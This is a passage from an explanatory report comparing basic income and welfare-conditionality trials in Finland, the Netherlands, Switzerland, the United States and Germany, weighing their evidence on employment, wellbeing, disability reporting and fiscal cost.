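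Such a small response is surprising, given how much more participants could gain from a job. An earlier Canadian trial temporarily topped up the wages of long-term welfare recipients who took full-time work. Verho and colleagues calculate that employment among the Finns would have risen by about 25% if they had responded as strongly as the Canadians. The largest plausible increase in the first year was 11%.

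The Canadian participants were mostly single mothers, and their top-up was most generous for low-paid full-time jobs. The Finnish gain was largest at wages above €1,700, which many participants may have had little chance of earning. A third of the Finnish participants had only a basic education, and 16% had a medical condition that weakened their job prospects.

### Why participants stayed with the employment service

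Most basic income recipients kept using the employment service even though they no longer had to. In 2017 they spent an average of 97 days in training, subsidised jobs and similar programmes, only 11% fewer than the comparison group. About two-thirds agreed on a new employment plan.

Losing the duty could have reduced work while the better reward for working increased it, and the two effects could have cancelled out in the employment result. Verho and colleagues consider this unlikely, because so few people used the loss of the duty to avoid the service that it can hardly have had a large effect on employment.

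That argument is reasonable, but money probably kept some participants in the programmes. Participants could receive a daily supplement and an expense allowance, which together added nearly 14% to the average participant's unemployment benefit. Parents had to stay registered to get their top-ups. The trial is therefore weaker evidence on whether unemployed people would attend meetings and courses that paid them nothing.

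Spending on sickness benefits fell by almost half, from €216 to €116 per person in the first year. These benefits also excuse people from looking for work, and some participants may no longer have needed to do as some British claimants do and present themselves as ill. But the agency deducted the basic income from other benefits, so a sickness claim would have brought most participants little extra money. That alone could explain the fall.

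A survey at the end of the trial found that basic income recipients had clearly higher wellbeing on many measures. According to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*, the researchers had not surveyed people at the start and could not tell whether the basic income was responsible. Random selection would normally make up for a missing first survey, but most people in both groups did not respond. If contented recipients were more willing to answer questions about their basic income, the survey would show a benefit even if there was none.

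### Three separate changes in the Netherlands

Dutch cities tested the duty to look for work and the financial reward separately. Social assistance, the country's means-tested benefit of last resort, paid a single person up to €992 a month in 2018. Recipients must apply for jobs and accept any available job, even one that does not suit their skills. If recipients do not comply, cities can cut the benefit by 30% to 100% for up to three months.

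Muffels, Edzes and colleagues (2021), in *Which Regime Works Best in Social Welfare*, compared eight local trials that ran from late 2017 to 2019 and involved more than 4,000 people. The cities assigned volunteers at random to the ordinary rules or to a new regime. One regime exempted people from the duty to apply for jobs and join programmes. Another gave people more help from a caseworker and a say in what form it took. In six of the cities, some participants could keep more of their earnings, and three of these cities combined this with the exemption or the extra help.

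The third change, which let recipients keep more of their earnings, was modest. Suppose a recipient earned €400 a month from a part-time job. Under the ordinary rules, she could keep €100 a month for six months and then nothing. In the trial, she could keep €200 a month throughout. The cap was €202 a month, so she gained almost nothing from earning more than €400 unless she earned enough to leave social assistance altogether.

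Utrecht's trial is especially useful because it tested the three changes separately. The table shows the share of each group working more than 12 hours a week.

| Group in Utrecht | 16 months after the start | 21 months after the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 12% | 15% |
| Exemption from duties | No significant difference | 24% |
| More intensive help | 20% | 22% |
| Keeping more earnings | 19% | No clear difference |

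In the official evaluation, *Evaluation experiments for social assistance benefit recipients*, de Boer, Bolhaar and colleagues (2020) found no significant effect of exemption on employment after 16 months in any of the six cities covered. But they warned that the results from Groningen, Nijmegen and Tilburg might not reflect the new rules alone. In Nijmegen, for example, the groups differed before the trial began. In Groningen, the people who stayed on the ordinary rules did better than similar people whom the city had not invited, perhaps because they knew they were in an experiment and tried harder.

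Verlaat and Zulkarnain (2022) report the later results in *Vervolgonderzoek experimenten Participatiewet*, a follow-up for the Dutch government. In Deventer and Wageningen, exemption still had no significant effect. In Utrecht, 13% of the exempted group were working more than 27 hours a week, compared with 8% under the ordinary rules. Exemption may have made people more self-reliant, or the return of the duties after the trial may have pushed them into work. The pandemic also disrupted the job market during these months.

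Letting people keep more of their earnings may have made them less likely to work longer hours later. In Wageningen, 12% of those allowed to keep more were working more than 27 hours a week 21 months after the trial, compared with 21% of those under the ordinary rules. Verlaat and Zulkarnain suggest that participants had looked for part-time jobs and then moved into full-time work less often.

A later study of Amsterdam and Rotterdam, *Incentivizing social assistance recipients* (2026), found a clearer gain. It compared the two cities, which let recipients keep more of their earnings, with places that did not. The more generous rules raised the share of recipients with a job by about 0.9 percentage points. This is a 16% increase, which is large only because so few recipients had been working. The effects were largest for young people, women, parents and people without health problems.

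### How much the Dutch trials could detect

The Dutch trials were too small to settle which regime worked best. *What works* (Verlaat 2018), the registration for the Utrecht trial, lists between 187 and 189 people in each group. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much people in a group differ from one another). This means it could reliably detect a rise in the share of people working from 12% to about 22%, but would probably miss a rise to 17%. A trial of this size will also tend to find a small true effect statistically significant only when chance has exaggerated it.

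Even analyses of the same trial rank the regimes differently. In the official evaluation, extra help raised part-time work in Utrecht and exemption had no significant effect. *Conditionality vs. Autonomy* (Verlaat, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2020) found instead that exemption raised employment and led to better jobs, while extra help had no significant effect. The version published in 2026, summarised in Verlaat's updated registration, again found that exemption raised employment, with an effect that grew over time, but it includes a caution about the sample size.

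Cities also enforced the ordinary rules loosely, so exemption may not have changed much for some people. They used sanctions in only 10% to 15% of cases, and a full-time caseworker could have 100 to 400 clients. Many long-term recipients rarely heard from their caseworker. In most cities, participants were more educated than other recipients, and they had usually spent less time on benefits. People who had given up on work may have been less likely to volunteer, and removing the duty to look for work might affect them differently.

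### Health, trust and unpaid activity

None of the Dutch regimes significantly improved health in any city. Participants rated their health at only about 5 out of 10, and Muffels and colleagues think such small changes were unlikely to help people with serious physical or mental illness. Wellbeing did not reliably improve either. It was significantly lower among exempted people in Groningen and people who received extra help in Oss, though the Oss result may reflect differences between the groups rather than the help itself.

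These surveys, unlike the Finnish one, asked people the same questions near the start and again later. But people who found jobs often stopped responding, so the surveys may have missed some of those who had gained most.

Trust improved more than health. In Oss, both exempted participants and those who got extra help trusted their caseworkers more, and in Tilburg extra help had the same effect. Trust in other people rose among exempted participants in Oss and among those who got extra help in Groningen. There were signs in all three cities that the comparison group behaved unusually, so even these gains are uncertain.

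Exemption might also free people to do useful things other than paid work. The ordinary Dutch rules require recipients to get permission before they volunteer, study or care intensively for a relative, because these activities might interfere with finding a job. *Fewer obligations for welfare recipients, more social and economic activities* reports that people in a randomised Dutch trial did more of these activities when they had fewer obligations. However, Verlaat and colleagues found no effect on participation in social activities in Utrecht.

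### When requirements do shorten unemployment

Other studies have found that requirements get people without disabilities off unemployment benefits faster, whereas sanctions on disabled claimants have mostly failed to do so. In *Job Search Autonomy*, Arni, Schiprowski and Stumpe (2022) studied the Swiss canton of Bern after it sharply reduced the number of applications that unemployed people had to make and stopped requiring them to apply for particular vacancies. People searched less, considered a narrower range of jobs and stayed unemployed longer than they would have under the old rules.

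Finding work sooner does not always leave people better off. Patrick Arni, Rafael Lalive and Jan van Ours studied sanctions in Switzerland, where officials warn people before deciding whether to cut their benefits. *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (2013) found that both warnings and cuts made people find jobs faster, but also made more people leave the labour force. People who had only been warned and people who had lost benefits both earned less in their next job, and the second group's jobs also ended sooner. Overall, a sanction lowered people's income after unemployment. The researchers had to use statistical models to allow for differences between people who were sanctioned and people who were not, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would be.

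The help that comes with a requirement can also matter more than the requirement. *Empirical Evaluation of Broader Job Search Requirements for Unemployed Workers*, by van der Klaauw and Vethaak, describes a Dutch experiment with 130,000 people who had been unemployed for at least six months. Some were randomly assigned to an extra meeting with a caseworker, who could require them to apply for jobs outside their usual field, at lower pay or further from home. People invited to the meeting found work sooner because of the meeting itself, not the duty to search more widely.

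Formal threats may do little by themselves. *Investigating the impact of integration agreements on labour market outcomes* (van den Berg, 2026) reports a trial in which some new welfare recipients signed an agreement about their duties, and some of them also received a notice of the legal consequences of breaking it. Neither version affected how soon people left welfare or found work, compared with people who had no agreement for the first six months.

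Differences between the people studied may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who has just lost a job can often find another by applying more widely, so requiring this can shorten unemployment. Most of the Finnish and Dutch participants had been out of work for longer, and many had poor health or little education. Sending more applications may not have helped them much, even when vacancies were not scarce.

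Lifting the duty to look for work caused no detectable fall in employment among these long-term claimants. The Finnish trial makes a large fall unlikely, although the stronger financial incentive to work could have offset a small one. The Dutch trials did not always change this incentive when they removed the duty, and in Utrecht exempted people eventually worked more. But based on the evidence from Bern, lifting the duty for people who have recently lost a job would probably lengthen their unemployment somewhat.

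## The American trials: 1,000 dollars a month for three years

American trials, unlike the Finnish one, have made people better off even if they stayed out of work, so they can show how a higher income affects work. One of the largest gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They kept all of it however much they earned, so any reduction in work was an income effect.

### Who took part

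OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through the research organisation OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Altman had often said that some form of basic income might become necessary as AI replaced workers.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago whose household income in 2019 was no more than three times the federal poverty line. That income averaged $29,900, so the payments of $12,000 a year raised it by 40%. They ran from November 2020 to October 2023.

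A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys. About 97% of participants completed the main survey after 18 months and 96% after 30 months. The researchers also obtained employers' payroll reports from the two states. On randomly chosen days, participants recorded in 15-minute blocks everything they did, using a phone app.

The study excluded people who received Social Security Disability Insurance and anyone whose household received Supplemental Security Income, because the payments could have made them lose those benefits. So it cannot show how people on the main disability benefits would respond to extra cash. But almost a third of participants reported a disability at the start, so the study covers many disabled people who received neither benefit.

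### A moderate fall in work

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year (5.4%) lower than the comparison group's. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, with a plausible range of about 1 to 7 points, and worked one to two hours less a week.

Incomes rose steeply in both groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic, so recipients' incomes mostly still rose, but by less than they would have without the payments. The table uses averages from OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

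| Individual yearly income | Recipients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $21,355 | $21,217 |
| Third year, without the payments | $36,278 | $38,167 |
| Third year, with the payments | $48,278 | $38,767 |

The average fall of an hour or two of work a week came mostly from a small number of people having no job, rather than from people working shorter weeks. Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours, and at the start 44% of participants with jobs wanted to work either more or less than they did.

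Participants and their partners together worked an average of 2.5 fewer hours a week, and partners accounted for about half of that reduction. The average includes the two-thirds of participants who did not live with a partner, so the figures imply that each partner worked roughly three to four fewer hours a week, although this estimate is imprecise.

The gap in employment widened during the second and third years, then began to narrow as the payments neared their end and recipients looked harder for work. After the payments stopped, the gap in the payroll records was smaller and no longer statistically significant. So three years of payments did not clearly reduce recipients' chances of working afterwards. Payments with no end date would not give recipients the same reason to return to work.

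### Who cut back most

OpenResearch found no significant effect on work among people over 30, but those under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Single parents who received 1,000 dollars a month worked 2.8 hours less a week than those in the comparison group. In the 2026 analysis, people without a degree worked about two hours less, while graduates' hours barely changed.

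Graduates' small response is weak evidence of how displaced office workers would respond. These graduates had low incomes, and most of the differences between subgroups could be due to chance. When researchers compare many subgroups, a few will differ by luck, and these results did not hold up once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The effect also looked larger in Texas than in Illinois. Vivalt and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including lower living costs and a weaker safety net in Texas. Employment was also growing faster there, so recipients may have felt safer leaving a job because they expected to find another.

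### Why the estimate has doubled since 2024

In the first version of their paper, in July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues reported that individual income fell by $1,500 a year and employment by 2.0 points. By September 2025, they had raised these figures to $1,800 and 3.9 points. In the 2026 version, they changed the employment figure only slightly, to 4.1.

The choice between surveys and payroll records makes a large difference.

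| Source | Comparison group with a job | Effect of the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 74% | −2.3 points |
| Payroll records | 61% | −6.6 points |
| Combined | 63% | −4.1 points |

The combined estimate uses payroll records for people who agreed to share them and whom the researchers could match, and survey answers for people who did not agree. Payroll records miss most self-employment and gig work, so they show lower employment than the surveys in both groups. If the payments had led people to swap ordinary jobs for gig work, employment would have fallen in the payroll records but not in the surveys. But the surveys show no increase in gig, contract or temporary work.

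Recipients may instead have overstated how much they worked. The research team found that recipients came to value work more and to judge people without jobs more harshly, so some may have been reluctant to admit they had stopped working. The surveys may also be less accurate. Neither explanation is proven, but both suggest the survey figure is too low.

The 19th (2024) quoted Luke Shaefer, a University of Michigan professor who studies cash payments, as saying of the 2024 results that it was hard to see the employment effects "as anything but modest". The estimated fall in employment is now twice as large. But if the payments drew few people into work, about 19 in 20 recipients still made the same choice about having a job as they would have without the money.

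### Sixteen cents for each dollar

Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year. Their own income fell by $1,800 a year, about 16 cents for each extra dollar they received (a marginal propensity to earn of about −0.16). Wages and salaries alone fell by about $1,600, or 14 cents per extra dollar.

The fall for the whole household was about $3,200, or 28 cents per dollar. This figure is less certain because participants had to estimate their household's income as a single number. Their answers to a similar question about their own income exaggerated the fall, so the researchers scaled the household figure down from $4,300 in the same proportion. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be 38 cents per dollar.

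The figure for individuals is slightly below the 20 cents that Gelber and colleagues found among people on disability insurance, but it is too imprecise to show a real difference. It is little evidence that healthier people respond much less to extra money.

Recipients also saved very little. Under the standard economic model of saving, a 30-year-old who gets three years of payments should save about 90% of the money for later life, and so hardly change how much they work now. Recipients treated the payments as income to live on. A temporary trial may therefore be a better guide to a permanent payment than the model implies, though still an imperfect one.

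Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the lost work reduced tax revenue by only about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, because people on low incomes pay little tax on their earnings. A payment that also went to high earners could reduce tax revenue more, since they pay higher tax rates.

### More leisure, but no better jobs

Recipients did about 1.4 hours less paid work a week on average. Their phone diaries show that the largest increase was in leisure, followed by travel other than commuting and a mixed group of other activities. Average time spent on childcare, exercise, job searching and self-improvement hardly changed. This gives little support to the argument, often made by supporters of cash payments, that people who work less will spend the time on children, study or finding a better job.

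Individual recipients made different choices. OpenResearch describes Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son, and Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week and stopped to rest. Lisa used the money to take a lower-paid job with better prospects, and two years later was earning nearly six figures. But there were too few cases like Lisa's to raise average pay.

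The researchers assessed job quality using 35 measures, including pay, security, training and treatment by managers. They found no improvement and could rule out even a small one. Average pay was about $17 an hour, and the largest plausible increase was 58 cents. Before seeing the results, economists from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network, had predicted that wages would rise.

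Recipients had more time to find a suitable job. Their average spell out of work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's 7.8 months. They were 6 percentage points more likely to look for a job, but they sent fewer applications. Some told OpenResearch that they wanted more interesting or meaningful work, yet the jobs they took were no better overall. Perhaps local employers were not offering better jobs to people with their qualifications, and the payments alone could not change that.

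Recipients also became more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not clearly increase. The payments did not significantly raise the number who completed degrees either. The study could have missed benefits that take longer than three years to appear, particularly among younger recipients, whose enrolment in education seemed to rise slightly.

The extra leisure still has value. Recipients chose it over income they could have earned, and someone who has been working 72 hours a week may badly need it. But free time may be worth more to someone who chose it and could return to work than to someone who cannot find a job.

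### Wellbeing gains that faded after a year

In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives and reported more positive feelings than the comparison group. The effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant in the second year. By the end of the study, the estimates were slightly negative, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large reductions in stress and better access to food, but these gains were also short-lived. After the first year, recipients' mental health was no better than the comparison group's, and by the second year the researchers could rule out even very small improvements. Recipients used more hospital, emergency and dental care, but neither their own reports nor clinical tests showed better physical health.

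Vivalt and colleagues relate the pattern to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to get used to better circumstances and return to their earlier level of happiness. On this account, the first payments brought relief, but within a year or two $1,000 a month seemed normal.

Another possible explanation is the pandemic. The payments began when many people were out of work, so the money may have relieved more worry then than it did later. By the end of the study, the share of the comparison group with a job had risen from 59% to 74%, and many of them probably felt more secure. The gap between the groups could therefore have closed even if recipients had not gotten used to the money. Prices also rose quickly in these years, so each payment bought less.

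Recipients may have become anxious as the payments neared their end, but that cannot explain why the gains had already faded in the second year. The trial cannot separate the other two explanations, because nobody started receiving the payments after the pandemic.

Gains in wellbeing do not always fade this quickly. In a randomised trial among Black women in Georgia, recipients still reported less mental distress and better sleep than the comparison group after two years, according to *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026). Some research on lottery winners has found lasting improvements, and a German trial that also paid people for three years found greater life satisfaction. Still, the OpenResearch results are a strong reason not to judge a long-term payment by its first year, because a one-year trial would have missed the fading.

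### More people reporting a disability

Recipients became more likely to say that a health problem or disability limited the work they could do. Across the two main follow-up surveys, 28% of the comparison group said this, and the payments raised the share by 4.2 percentage points, or about 42 of the 1,000 recipients. By the final survey, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Recipients' payments did not depend on their health, so they had nothing to gain from these answers, unlike the British claimants who had to present their problems as medical.

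One possible explanation is that recipients saw doctors more often and learned about conditions they already had. The increase in hospital and emergency care fits this explanation, and treatment could explain why the difference shrank by the end. However, Miller and colleagues found no change in how easily recipients said they could get health care, or in several measures of preventive care. Extra visits to a dentist or an emergency department might not lead to many new diagnoses of conditions that limit work.

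Recipients' health could also have got worse, perhaps because they were less active after leaving a job. This seems unlikely, since the researchers found almost no effect on physical health and no lasting effect on mental health.

Vivalt and colleagues suggest a third possibility: people who had stopped working began to think of themselves as disabled because that gave them an acceptable reason for not having a job. Recipients' harsher views of people without jobs make this plausible, but the timing fits poorly. In the payroll records, the employment gap grew from about 4 points halfway through the study to 7 points near the end. If recipients had been using disability to explain why they weren't working, reports of disability should have grown too.

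Some recipients may already have had a health condition and worked despite it until the payments let them stop. OpenResearch describes Tessa, who had a brain injury and had repeatedly been refused disability benefits. She was working 20 hours a week in a warehouse, and the job was damaging her health. She quit, lived on the payments and had an operation she had been putting off, but she did not work again during the study. Someone who has to work to pay the rent may say that a condition does not limit them, then answer differently once they can afford to stop.

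Chance may also have contributed. Before the larger payments began, 33.8% of future recipients reported a disability, compared with 31.0% of the comparison group. The researchers' method can adjust for such differences, but if it adjusted only partly, the true rise was smaller than 4.2 points. Diagnosis and people like Tessa seem to fit the evidence better than worsening health does, but we cannot tell from the study how much each contributed.

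These results come from survey answers rather than benefit claims, so they do not show whether more people would apply for a disability benefit if they also received a basic income. A government that paid both would need to know this. Tessa kept applying while she received the payments, but for other people $1,000 a month might make a long and uncertain claim less worthwhile.

### What 122 pilots add

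OpenResearch's study was one of many American trials, most of them run by cities and charities. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 trials that began between 2017 and 2025, which together paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. The average trial paid $616 a month for a year and a half.

Only 30 of the 122 were randomised trials with published results on employment. In those trials, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but results from individual trials ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

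| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on the share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 a month for one year | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | About $400 a month for nine months | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $1,000 a month for three years | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | About $450 a month for two years | −5 points |

The overall average is higher because it gives a trial with 130 recipients in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as much weight as the one in Los Angeles. When the trials are weighted by number of recipients, the average across all 30 is a fall of about 0.4 points.

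Small trials can easily show large effects by chance. Suppose a city pays 150 people and compares them with 150 others, about half of each group would have jobs anyway, and the money has no effect on work. More than a third of such trials would still show an employment gap of at least 5 percentage points in either direction. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer.

Many of the trials also lost track of participants. On average, 37% were missing from the results, which could have biased the findings, just as low response could have biased the Finnish survey. The trials also defined work differently. For example, one in Baltimore counted unpaid household work as employment.

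The Los Angeles trial lost 55% of its original participants, so its result deserves less confidence than its size suggests. Leaving it out barely changes the average for the large trials, which becomes a fall of about 3 points. But that average then rests on only three trials, and the Chelsea trial, which made the smallest payments for the shortest time, had no detectable effect. Corinth and Mayhew point out that the average response in the large trials roughly matches earlier research on how people react to extra income. A small fall in work is therefore a better expectation than the small rise in the overall average.

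Supporters of guaranteed income often cite much more favourable figures. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that employment rose from 37% to 66% during a pilot in Seattle and from 49% to 63% during one in Saint Paul, Minnesota. These figures compare the same people before and after, at a time when many Americans were returning to work. In the OpenResearch study, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients, but it rose slightly more among a comparison group who received only $50 a month, so the rise is not evidence that the larger payments increased employment.

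None of the 30 trials ended before the pandemic began, and nearly all were short. The longest, Baby's First Years, gave low-income mothers $333 a month for 76 months, and its evaluators found no effect on whether the mothers worked. This is some evidence that longer payments don't necessarily reduce work more than shorter ones, but $333 a month is far too little to live on without a job.

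## The German trial: 1,200 euros a month for three years

In the OpenResearch trial, gains in wellbeing faded after about a year. In a German trial that began seven months later and also paid people for three years, recipients still felt better than the comparison group 18 months after the last payment. The researchers also found no fall in employment, but their analysis covered only 107 recipients.

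### Two million applicants, 122 recipients

In August 2020 the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") and the research institute DIW Berlin asked for applicants, and 2,048,370 people had signed up by December. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, about 140,000 private donors paid for the trial. From June 2021, recipients got €1,200 a month, tax-free, however much they earned.

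The charity could afford only 122 recipients. Bohmeyer (2021), in *Here's how participants were selected for the Basic Income Pilot Project*, explains that such a small group could not produce meaningful results if its members differed widely. Participants therefore had to be aged 21 to 40, live alone and take home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. People on long-term unemployment benefits could not take part, because the payments would have reduced those benefits.

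The research plan, *Experimental evaluation of a Basic Income Pilot in Germany* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2021), describes how recipients were chosen. The charity invited 20,000 eligible applicants to a survey, aiming for equal numbers of supporters and opponents of basic income. The researchers sorted people who completed it into groups of 32 with similar incomes, education, wellbeing and other characteristics. They then picked two recipients at random from each of 53 groups, plus one extra. Grouping people first makes recipients and non-recipients more alike than a simple lottery would, which is especially useful in a small trial. The comparison group had 1,580 people. The analysis leaves out 15 of the 122 recipients because they had agreed to talk to journalists, which might have changed their survey answers.

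About 94% of participants were working when the trial began, and their average take-home income was about €1,930 a month. The payments came on top of their wages and raised the average participant's income by about 62%. If that person had lost their job and lived only on the €1,200, their income would have fallen by 38%. The trial is therefore better evidence of how extra money affects workers than of how people would cope without work.

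### Employment held steady, but hours may have fallen

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) draws on employers' reports to the social security system for the 99 recipients and 1,278 others who agreed to share them. These records exclude civil servants and self-employed people, so the researchers also asked about work in surveys every six months. The table's figures for hours and training come from the surveys.

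| Outcome over the three years | Estimated effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a job | −0.3 points | −5 to +5 |
| Share of days with a full-time job | −5.1 points | −10 to 0 |
| Share of days with a part-time job | +3.0 points | −3 to +9 |
| Hours worked per week | −1.3 hours | −3.3 to +0.6 |
| In training or education | +2.6 points | −3 to +8 |
| Working for a new employer | −4.0 points | −10 to +2 |

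None of these effects is statistically significant. The estimates suggest that a few recipients moved from full-time to part-time work, mostly in the middle of the trial. The estimated fall in hours is similar to the American one, though in the United States it came mainly from fewer people having jobs.

Recipients sent about one job application every six months, compared with 1.5 in the comparison group, and were no more likely to change employers, although the researchers had expected the money to help people move to jobs they liked better. Self-employment and volunteering did not increase significantly either, as Jürgen Schupp, one of the researchers, had expected they would. In UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth*, an interview on a site that campaigns for basic income, he says the small sample may be the reason.

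### How large a fall the trial could have missed

The employment estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it. An estimate has to be about twice its standard error (1.96 times) to count as statistically significant:

1.96 × 2.5 = 4.9 points

A true effect of exactly that size would still be missed half the time, because chance would push the estimate below the threshold as often as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, researchers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors:

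2.8 × 2.5 = 7 points

OpenResearch estimated that employment fell by 4.1 percentage points in its own trial. The German trial would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting a fall that large, which would have meant about four fewer people in work among its 99 recipients.

The estimate also depends on the method. The researchers compared how much each group's employment had changed since the year before the trial, which makes the result more precise. When they compared only employment during the trial, recipients' employment was 2.9 points lower, with a plausible range from 9 points lower to 3 points higher. The results make it very unlikely that the payments caused a mass exit from work, but they cannot show that Germans responded less than Americans did.

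Earnings lead to the same conclusion. The researchers' figures imply that recipients' pay before tax was about €120 a month lower than it would have been without the payments, or 10 cents lower for each euro they received. The plausible range runs from a fall of 25 cents to a rise of 5 cents, and the American fall in wages of 14 cents per dollar is well within it.

### Why €1,200 could cost a government €1,290

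People who earn less also pay less tax. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that each recipient paid €42 a month less in income tax, and that recipients and their employers together paid €49 less in social insurance contributions. Unemployment benefits rose by about €3. Together, the lost revenue and extra benefits come to about €94 a month per recipient, which the researchers round to €90, or 7.5% of the payment. If a government had paid for the trial, each €1,200 payment would have cost it about €1,290.

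This estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from an extra cost of about 19% to a small saving. It excludes the effects of the taxes that a national scheme would need, which could also change how much people work.

In the American trial, the government lost only about 4 cents in tax revenue for each dollar paid out, although earnings fell by at least as much. Germany taxes workers more heavily. Social insurance contributions alone come to about 40% of pay, half of which the employer covers, so the same fall in work costs the government more.

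### Wellbeing gains that outlasted the payments

The March 2026 update of *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) adds results from surveys taken 6 and 18 months after the payments stopped. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A gain of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 62nd from the bottom.

| Measure | During the payments | 6 months after | 18 months after |
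|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Purpose in life | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with sleep | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Satisfaction with income | 0.55 | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.13 (not significant) |

The gains in mental health, purpose and overall life satisfaction stayed fairly constant through the third year. Only the gain in satisfaction with income shrank during the payments, from 0.68 after six months to 0.35 at the end. Recipients seem to have got used to having more money without losing the other benefits. Satisfaction with work hardly changed at first, then rose in the second half of the trial.

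These figures may be somewhat too high. Recipients happened to report slightly lower wellbeing than the comparison group before the payments began, and people with an unusually low score in one survey tend to recover by the next. The main estimates measure change since the start, so they would count that recovery as an effect of the money. Ignoring the starting scores lowers the average gain on the combined wellbeing index from 0.38 to 0.27. That gain is still substantial and statistically significant, but the effect on purpose in life is no longer clearly significant.

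Another possible problem is that the comparison group was disappointed to miss out on the money, but this probably explains little of the gap between the groups. People in the comparison group did become a little less satisfied with their lives, but their mental health hardly changed. Their satisfaction also followed much the same path as that of similar people in a national survey.

Recipients saved an average of €779 a month, while the comparison group saved €332. The extra €447 is more than a third of the payment and would add up to about €16,000 over three years. Recipients also gave away about €90 a month more, mostly to family and friends, spent more on travel and leisure, and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. The evidence on sleep is less clear. The estimated increase was about 2.5 hours a week when the researchers measured change since the start, but 1.2 hours, which was not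 statistically significant, when they compared the groups directly.

### From financial security to a sense of control

Bohmann and colleagues think the money worked by giving people more control over their lives. Someone with savings and a guaranteed income worries less about a broken boiler or a lost job. She can see friends more often, rest or turn down overtime. These changes improve her wellbeing and may last after the payments stop. Maximilian Kasy, who also worked on the trial, and Lukas Lehner add in *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that people value having choices for its own sake.

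Several results fit this account. Recipients felt more in control of their lives than the comparison group, by 0.32 standard deviations. When the researchers asked them at the end to describe the money's effects in their own words, 72% mentioned financial security and 25% mentioned greater freedom of choice. The wellbeing gains also lasted after satisfaction with income had faded, which suggests they did not depend only on having more to spend.

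But the trial tested only the effect of money, so it cannot show whether feeling more in control made recipients happier. Being happier may instead have made them feel more in control. Savings could also have reduced stress directly, without changing how people lived. The researchers first asked about control after the payments had begun, so they cannot tell whether recipients already felt more in control beforehand, and they describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. A stronger test would vary control while keeping the money the same, for example by paying some people individually and others through a shared household account.

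### Why the German gains lasted and the American ones faded

Miller and colleagues can rule out an average improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations in Americans' mental health over the three years. The lowest plausible improvement in the German trial is 0.16 standard deviations, or about 0.10 if the analysis ignores starting scores. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, although small trials often produce misleading results.

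Bohmann and colleagues mainly emphasize who controlled the money. Each German recipient lived alone at the start and could spend all of it as they chose, while the American payment went to households with an average of three people. This explanation is plausible, but two-thirds of the Americans did not live with a partner with whom they might have had to negotiate spending. They may still have had to spend some of the money on children. Comparing Americans who lived alone with those who did not would help settle the question.

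The Germans started out better off, which may have let them turn the payments into lasting security. Based on income alone, the Americans should have benefited more, since an extra dollar usually matters more to a poorer person. But the Germans had average wealth of about €25,000, and nearly all had jobs. Only 58% of the Americans were working at the start, and their households had little or no wealth apart from property. The Americans saved very little of the money, so by the third year they may have felt hardly more secure than before. Saving could also explain why the Germans' gains lasted after the payments ended, although the trial cannot separate the effect of saving from those of sleep, friendships or a better job.

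The American data weaken the case that health care explains the different results in the two trials. Germany has nearly universal health insurance, while 29% of the American participants were uninsured at the start and 27% had skipped care because of the cost. But American recipients spent only about $20 a month more on medical care, a small part of their $1,000. If poor access to care had prevented gains in mental health, the Americans who had skipped care should have benefited least. Instead, they were the only group with a positive estimated effect, though it was not statistically significant.

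The Americans' lower employment cannot account for much either. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that losing the social contact and daily routine of work may have cancelled out some of the benefit of the money. But employment fell by only about 4 percentage points. Even if leaving a job lowered a person's wellbeing by one standard deviation, the average among all recipients would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations.

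The pandemic may help to explain why the American gains shrank, but not why German recipients were still doing better in late 2025.

The participants had applied to a charity that campaigns for basic income, so recipients may have reported feeling well to help its case. The researchers found little sign of this. Recipients were no more likely than the comparison group to support basic income at the end of the trial, and their reports about their work matched official records. However, all the evidence on wellbeing is self-reported, because too few participants sent usable hair samples for the researchers to measure a stress hormone as planned.

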